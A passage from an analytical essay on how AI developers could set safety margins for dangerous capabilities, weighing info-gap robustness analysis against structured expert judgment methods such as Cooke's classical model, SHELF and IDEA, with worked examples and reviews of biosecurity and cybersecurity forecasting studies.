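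The agreement can fail when losses jump. In one counterexample, two options violate the requirement at the same horizon of uncertainty, so info-gap analysis rates them equally even though one always has the lower loss. An AI ability that appeared suddenly could cause such a jump.

### Starting from a bad estimate

Sniedovich's other objection, which is more serious for AI, is that the analyst widens the set around one estimate until something fails, and learns nothing about the possibilities further out. Under severe uncertainty, the estimate may be a wild guess and the truth may be far from it. *Fooled by Local Robustness* (Sniedovich, 2012) made this case in a risk analysis journal. Ben-Haim replied in the same issue that robustness justifies confidence only near the estimate if it is small, but over a wide range if it is large. He left it to the analyst to judge what counts as large.

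In the simple buffer example, ignoring the distant possibilities does no harm because a larger gain is always worse. The scheme holds for every gain up to 1.5x between tests and fails for every gain above that. However, a developer that guessed a gain of 1.1x instead of 1.316x would report an *h* of 3.3 instead of 0.48 for the same buffer, so it could make any margin look robust by starting from an optimistic guess.

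The developer could avoid this by publishing the break-even figure instead of *h*. The statement "our buffer fails if post-training gains exceed 1.5x between tests" doesn't depend on anyone's estimate, and outsiders could compare it with existing evidence now and with measured gains later. Most of the enhancements in Davidson and colleagues' survey were worth more than 5x. A single 5x enhancement would require a 20x buffer if it arrived between two tests and improved the dangerous ability by the same factor.

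Break-even figures are less helpful for comparing options, because the ranking can depend on the estimates and on the assumed size of their errors. If the new test's estimated distance were 7x instead of 8x, its robustness at a requirement of 5x would fall from 0.34 to 0.24, and the old test would be more robust. If the new test's distance could be wrong by a factor of 3 per unit of *h* instead of 4, the new test would be more robust even at a requirement of 4x.

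Ecologists, who have used the theory to plan conservation, have raised similar objections. In *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory*, Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013) were concerned about its sensitivity to the first estimate, its narrow focus around that estimate, arbitrary choices in the error model, and loose appeals to what is plausible. They didn't reject every use of the theory, but wanted its users to explain why it should give useful answers in their case. An AI developer could at least repeat the comparison with several first estimates and report whether the preferred option changed.

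### Robustness is not a probability

An *h* of 0.48 doesn't mean that the buffer has a 48% chance of holding. Two developers could both report an *h* of 1 and face very different risks, because post-training progress might be steady in one field and erratic in another. Ben-Haim accepts that *h* gives no information about likelihood, but argues that a more robust option is often also more likely to succeed, though nobody can say by how much.

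If one option tolerates everything that another tolerates and more, it is at least as likely to hold, whatever the true probabilities are. A 12x buffer, for example, survives every gain that a 6x buffer survives. This conclusion doesn't require info-gap theory. The old and new tests, however, depend on different uncertain quantities, so the more robust test is the better bet only if the developer has judged the relative errors in those quantities about right.

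The theory therefore does not determine how much robustness is enough. A developer could justify an *h* of 1 over an *h* of 0.5 by comparing what it would have to give up for each, but it would need some view of how large the error is likely to be to argue that 1 is sufficient.

### The missing system model

Info-gap analysis also requires a system model, and this is where the analogy with engineering is weakest. In *Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory*, Harp and Vesselinov (2018) studied how much of a contaminant spilled at Los Alamos National Laboratory had to be removed from the soil to keep groundwater within a legal limit. Nobody could predict how much would wash down in future, partly because one extreme storm could exceed anything on record. But Harp and Vesselinov had an equation for how a contaminant spreads and breaks down once it reaches the groundwater,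 so they could calculate how far the inflow could depart from the estimate before the water broke the limit.

An AI developer has no such equation connecting training and enhancements to danger. The rule that *k* × *G* must not exceed *B* assumes that a dangerous ability depends only on effective compute, and that gains from better tools count the same as gains from a larger training run. If either assumption is wrong, the buffer may fail even if the estimates of *B*, *k* and *G* are exactly right.

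Ben-Haim's uncertainty models can include whole curves as well as single numbers, so a developer could treat the curve relating effective compute to danger as uncertain. The result would then depend on which curves the developer allowed. In his lecture notes, a beam tolerates a larger error if the engineer knows that the load can vary only in certain patterns along its length. For AI, the corresponding knowledge would be that dangerous abilities rise smoothly with compute. If the developer allows curves with sudden jumps of any size, one of them will put the dangerous ability just past the warning line, and no buffer will have any robustness. If it allows only smooth curves, the robustness depends on an assumption that Barnett and Thiergart thought nobody could rigorously justify.

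Robust Decision Making, a related method, would at least avoid relying on one estimate. Mengesha (2026) recommends it in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Analysts test each strategy against hundreds of plausible futures and look for strategies that do acceptably in many of them. This is closer to what Sniedovich wants, which is to examine the whole range of possibilities or a representative sample of it. Mengesha's own proposal concerns coordination rather than margins, and would have companies and public bodies file their planned responses to crisis scenarios in a shared registry.

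A developer could compare buffers the same way, by simulating futures with different gains, different true distances, and both smooth and sudden progress. It would still have to choose which futures to simulate, and each one would need a rule for when a model becomes dangerous.

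## Structured expert judgment in place of a capability model

Info-gap analysis shows how large an error a margin can tolerate, but a developer still needs some estimate of how large the error is likely to be. Without a validated capability model, the obvious source for that estimate is people who know the field. Developers already consult such experts, but the security researchers who were unconcerned by Claude 3 Opus's hacking results in 2024, for example, gave no number that anyone could later compare with an outcome.

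In structured expert judgment, an analyst writes the questions in advance, every expert answers them in numbers, with a range as well as a best guess, and a stated rule combines the answers into one estimate. Some versions also test the experts on questions whose answers the analyst already knows. Regulators have long used such methods where data are scarce. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a 1990 assessment of five American nuclear plants drew on several hundred experts, who estimated hundreds of quantities over several years.

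### Cooke's classical model

The best-known method that tests its experts is the classical model, developed by the risk analyst Roger Cooke. As Calleo (2026) explains in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, experts first answer seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and they do not. For a panel on AI, a seed question might ask what share of novices completed a laboratory exercise in a finished but unpublished trial. For each question, an expert gives three values, called quantiles, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below.

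The three values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert judges their own uncertainty well, about 5% of the true answers will fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions with these results:

| Where the true answer fell | Expected, *e* | Observed, *n* | *n* ln(*n*/*e*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| below the 5% value | 0.5 | 3 | 5.38 |
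| between the 5% and 50% values | 4.5 | 3 | −1.22 |
| between the 50% and 95% values | 4.5 | 2 | −1.62 |
| above the 95% value | 0.5 | 2 | 2.77 |

The analyst adds up the last column and doubles the sum, which gives a statistic of about 10.6. A larger statistic means a worse match. A perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly by chance about 1.4% of the time, according to the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom (three, because the fourth count follows from the others). The expert's calibration score is therefore 0.014. This score is approximate because the distribution is accurate only for large numbers of questions, and there were ten. The expert was overconfident, since five of the ten true answers fell outside ranges that should have contained nine. An expert whose counts were 1, 4, 4 and 1 would score about 0.83.

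Experts could also be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The model therefore has a second score, for information, which measures how concentrated an expert's answer is compared with an even spread over the plausible range. For each bin, the analyst multiplies its probability *p* by ln(*p*/*r*), where *r* is the share of the range that the bin covers, and sums the results. If the range is 0 to 100, an expert who answers 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15.

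An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores. If the well-calibrated expert always gives the wider ranges and the overconfident one always gives the narrower ones, their products are 0.19 and 0.016. The overconfident expert then gets about 8% of the weight, despite an information score five times as high.

The analyst answers the question of interest with the pool, which is the weighted average of the experts' distributions. The analyst can also exclude everyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off. To choose the cut-off, the analyst tries different values and keeps the one at which the pool, scored as if it were another expert, does best on the seed questions.

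### Whether performance weights help

The main alternative to performance weighting is equal weighting, which needs no seed questions. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compares the two methods in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. Performance weighting did better on the seed questions in all but one study, but this is a weak test because the analysts had tuned the weights to those same questions.

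Colson and Cooke then set the weights using some of the seed questions and tested the pool on the rest. On a measure that combines calibration and information, performance weighting still did better in 26 of the 33 studies. But its calibration alone was worse than equal weighting's, so its advantage came from narrower ranges. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites a 2008 analysis by Robert Clemen that found the same pattern, and a 2009 comparison that found little difference between the methods.

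For a safety margin, a range that is too narrow is worse than one that is too wide, because a developer who acts at the cautious end of an overly narrow range will act too late, while an overly wide range only causes more false alarms. Weighting experts equally may therefore be the safer default, with seed questions used mainly to identify and exclude badly overconfident experts.

### Protocols that rely on discussion

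The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) requires experts to talk to one another, which the classical model does not. A facilitator trains them in probability and asks about their evidence and vested interests. Each expert then privately gives a minimum, a maximum, a median and quartiles. The facilitator shows everyone the resulting curves, and the group discusses them until it agrees on one distribution. Experts who can't agree on what they believe can instead try to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.

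The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) also includes a discussion, mainly to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence rather than to reach consensus. Experts make private estimates before the discussion and revise them privately afterward. The analyst then combines the revised estimates mathematically. For each quantity, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence.

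Williams and colleagues tried SHELF, the classical model and equal weights with one panel of experts helping to design a trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. All three methods beat the individual experts, and SHELF did best, but one panel is weak evidence for ranking the methods. For AI, the IDEA protocol has the advantage of keeping disagreements visible, and experts on AI risk disagree a great deal.

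### Forecasts of biological risk

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters, how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. The institute then asked how the estimates would change in thirteen scenarios in which AI had gained a particular ability. If AI matched a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test, the experts' median rose to 1.5%. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, it rose to 1.25%, or only to 0.4% if AI companies also guarded against jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's refusals) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

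Most experts expected the abilities in the study to arrive between 2030 and 2040. AI matched the virologists within months of the survey.

Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk was now about five times as high. But when Parry and colleagues later surveyed 77 forecasters about the laboratory trial with novices, the median risk for 2028 was again 0.3%. The panel was different, and the event was slightly broader because it included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Even so, the comparison suggests that people don't necessarily update as they say they will. The forecasters also disagreed widely, with a quarter putting the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

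After the forecasters learned that AI had not measurably helped the novices, 65 of them answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. They also estimated the risk under possible results of a future trial. Their median estimate was 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and 1.3% if half succeeded with AI. A regulator that wanted to keep the risk below 1% could use these answers to place a threshold between the two results, though Koessler and colleagues would want such estimates only to inform the choice.

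### From benchmark scores to risk estimates

SaferAI has used the IDEA protocol to link benchmark results to the risk of cyberattacks. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes its pilot, which covered the step of an attack in which a criminal group creates malware. The researchers told experts that the group had a 25% chance of success without AI. They showed the experts five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles that its makers rank by how long the fastest human team took, from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task was the hardest the group's AI model could solve.

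Seven of the 20 people invited answered every question, and the researchers excluded two people's responses because they had misunderstood. The experts thought that models available at the time would raise the chance of success to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%.

The experts worked in two groups and reached different conclusions. One group thought that a model able to solve hard puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other thought that real malware work was too messy for puzzle results to indicate much. This disagreement is another case of the proxy problem, and more puzzles would not settle it. A trial that measured how much a model helped people with realistic malware work would do more to settle it.

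A later SaferAI project estimated the yearly damage from whole attacks. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. A computer draws values from the experts' distributions many times to produce a distribution of total damage. The result could support a statement such as "if a model scores above this level, we are 90% confident that yearly damage will exceed $1 billion". However, errors in the factors also multiply, so if each of the four were half its true value, the total would be one-sixteenth of the true value.

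*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack. For ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, nine of the 43 invited experts took part. Each had to make 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, in each of two rounds. The estimates for the other eight kinds came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, using prompts that described five different security experts.

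The researchers compared the human and simulated panels on the ransomware case. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human panel's on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's. In two of the nine cases, the estimates implied that AI available in 2025 reduced the risk, partly because the model had given narrower ranges than those in its prompt. They advised against using the exact numbers for decisions.

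None of these studies weighted experts by their performance on seed questions. The Forecasting Research Institute reported medians, and SaferAI gave all its experts equal weight. Parry and colleagues came closest to Cooke's approach by ranking forecasters on 12 questions with known answers. The 15 most accurate put the risk of an outbreak at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the full group.

### Placing a warning line with a pooled distribution

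Suppose a developer has a quick biology test scored from 0 to 100. It treats tripling novices' success in a harmless laboratory exercise as a stand-in for the level of concern, and it wants to know the test score at which a model would have that effect. It asks two experts for their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for that score. One is unsure and answers 30, 60 and 85, while the other is confident and answers 55, 65 and 75.

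If the developer weights the experts equally and spreads each one's probability evenly within each bin, the pooled distribution has a median of 63.6 and a 5th percentile of 31.4. The developer could set its warning line at 31, about 32 points below the median. Unlike the sixfold buffer, this margin is based on a stated estimate of the error.

The developer has to pool the experts' distributions before finding the 5th percentile. Averaging the experts' 5% values would give 42.5, but in the pooled distribution the dangerous score has a 14% chance of lying below that point, rather than the intended 5%. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that combining quantiles instead of distributions also makes predictions less accurate, especially with equal weights.

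Performance weights would move the line. It would be at about 39 if the confident expert had 90% of the weight, and at about 30 if the unsure expert did. The confident expert alone would put it at 55, so giving the unsure expert 10% of the weight lowers it by about 16 points. This is useful if the unsure expert is right and a drawback if not.

The choice of the 5th percentile reflects a judgment that a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. For a developer that considers it 1,000 times as bad, the line would belong at about the 0.1th percentile, but the experts gave no estimates that far into the tail. The line's position would then depend on the shape assumed below each expert's 5% value. An even spread would put the line at a score of about 1, and a bell-shaped tail would put it at about 8. Structural engineers face the same arbitrary choice of distribution.

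### The shortage of good seed questions

A seed question should resemble the real question and have a known answer. Nobody has observed how much an AI model helps a terrorist make a weapon, so a panel of experts on AI would have to base its seed questions on benchmark scores, results of harmless trials or reported cyberattacks. An expert who forecasts benchmark scores well may still be poor at judging what a novice can do in a laboratory.

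Ten questions may also be too few. Williams and colleagues cite Clemen's view that the classical model probably needs more than ten to perform well, and Bolger and Rowe's estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

Seed questions about AI are also likely to depend on one another. Suppose all ten concern benchmark scores of models released in the same three months. If those models are stronger than expected, most of the true answers will be higher than predicted, and even a well-calibrated expert will score badly because of one surprise. In Calleo's simulations of dependent questions, the standard score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts instead of the intended 5%.

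Calleo's simplest correction is to treat dependent questions as a smaller number of independent ones. If the ten questions in the worked example were equivalent to six independent ones, the statistic would fall from 10.6 to 6.4 and the calibration score would rise from 0.014 to about 0.095. An analyst with a cut-off of 0.05 would then keep an expert whom the standard method excludes. In three real social science studies, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions were equivalent to 11 to 13 independent ones.

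Adding similar questions helps only up to a point. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them is equivalent to more than about 15 independent ones. A panel of experts on AI would therefore do better with a mixture of questions, such as ones about a hacking benchmark, a biology trial and the number of reported ransomware attacks.

### Shared blind spots

Weighting changes how much each expert's view counts, but it can't add a view that no one on the panel holds. If every expert thinks there is almost no chance that models will match virologists before 2028, and it happens in 2025, every weighted average will be wrong. Using a low percentile of the combined forecast protects the developer only if some experts gave ranges wide enough to include an early date.

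The developer can't simply shift every forecast towards greater danger either, because forecasters have erred in both directions. They expected AI to pass the virology test later than it did, but overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory. The shift would have improved the first forecast and made the second worse. A developer that cares mainly about missed dangers might accept that, but it should record the adjustment separately, so that others can tell the experts' view from the developer's caution.

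Credentials do not reliably predict who will be right. The virologists had the most relevant training but made the worst forecasts of the laboratory trial, while the superforecasters came closest, with a median forecast of 16% for novices with AI. The groups were small, so the difference may be partly chance, but it supports Cooke's principle of testing experts before relying on them.

Discussion can make a panel more confident without making it more accurate. In SaferAI's pilot, the members of each group moved towards a shared view, but the two groups remained far apart. A developer that had convened only one group would have seen misleading agreement. Running two panels separately is an inexpensive way to check for this, and the gap between their answers is a better sign of the uncertainty than the spread within either panel.

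### Panels that cannot keep up

Panels are also slow. Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a typical three-round Delphi study takes three to four months. Delphi is an older method in which experts revise their answers after seeing anonymous summaries. SaferAI's method takes up to a month of part-time work from each expert for a single kind of attack. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call Cooke's method "fairly demanding". Meanwhile, the best models went from solving about 20% of Cybench to more than half during 2025.

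SaferAI's questions partly avoid this problem. Its experts estimate the risk for any model that can solve a given task, so a developer can look up the estimate when a new model appears. The estimates remain usable until models solve nearly all the tasks or attackers and defenders change their behaviour.

Lorenz and Fritz propose replacing the human panel with language models, which can repeat a study whenever the evidence changes. They gave five simulated experts the published success rates of AI agents on three hacking benchmarks, with one result left out, and asked them to estimate it. The estimates of the two frontier models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true results and were off by about 5 percentage points on average. When they repeated an earlier study of rising sea levels with new observations, GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by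 11 to 28%.

The simulated experts' central estimates are impressive, but a safety margin depends on the range, and their ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80% of cases. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the missing agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. A developer testing a new frontier model is always in that position. Different prompts are also a weak substitute for different people. After the simulated experts saw a summary of one another's answers, the average difference between them fell from 2.4 points to 0.5, while the difference between base models hardly changed.

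### Rescoring on short-term forecasts

A standing panel could address several of these problems. The developer, or preferably an outside body, would ask the same experts every few months for 5%, 50% and 95% values on questions that will soon have answers, such as the next model's score on a private biology test or the result of a trial in progress. It would update the experts' scores as the answers arrived, and ask the long-term question again each time. Experts who had missed recent progress would lose influence within months, and the panel would see when its ranges had been too narrow. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute announced plans for a panel to forecast AI progress repeatedly, and for a short test to identify promising forecasters.

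If six questions were resolved each quarter, the panel would have 24 answers a year. That is enough to identify a forecaster whose medians are always late, or one as overconfident as the expert in the worked example. It is much less useful for checking the 5th percentile, which determines the warning line. If the true value fell below an expert's 5th percentile one time in ten instead of one in twenty, the expert would still have two or fewer such misses in 20 independent questions about 68% of the time, which would look acceptable. To catch four out of five such experts while wrongly flagging only one well-calibrated expert in twenty, the panel would need roughly 150 independent questions, which would take more than six years to collect.
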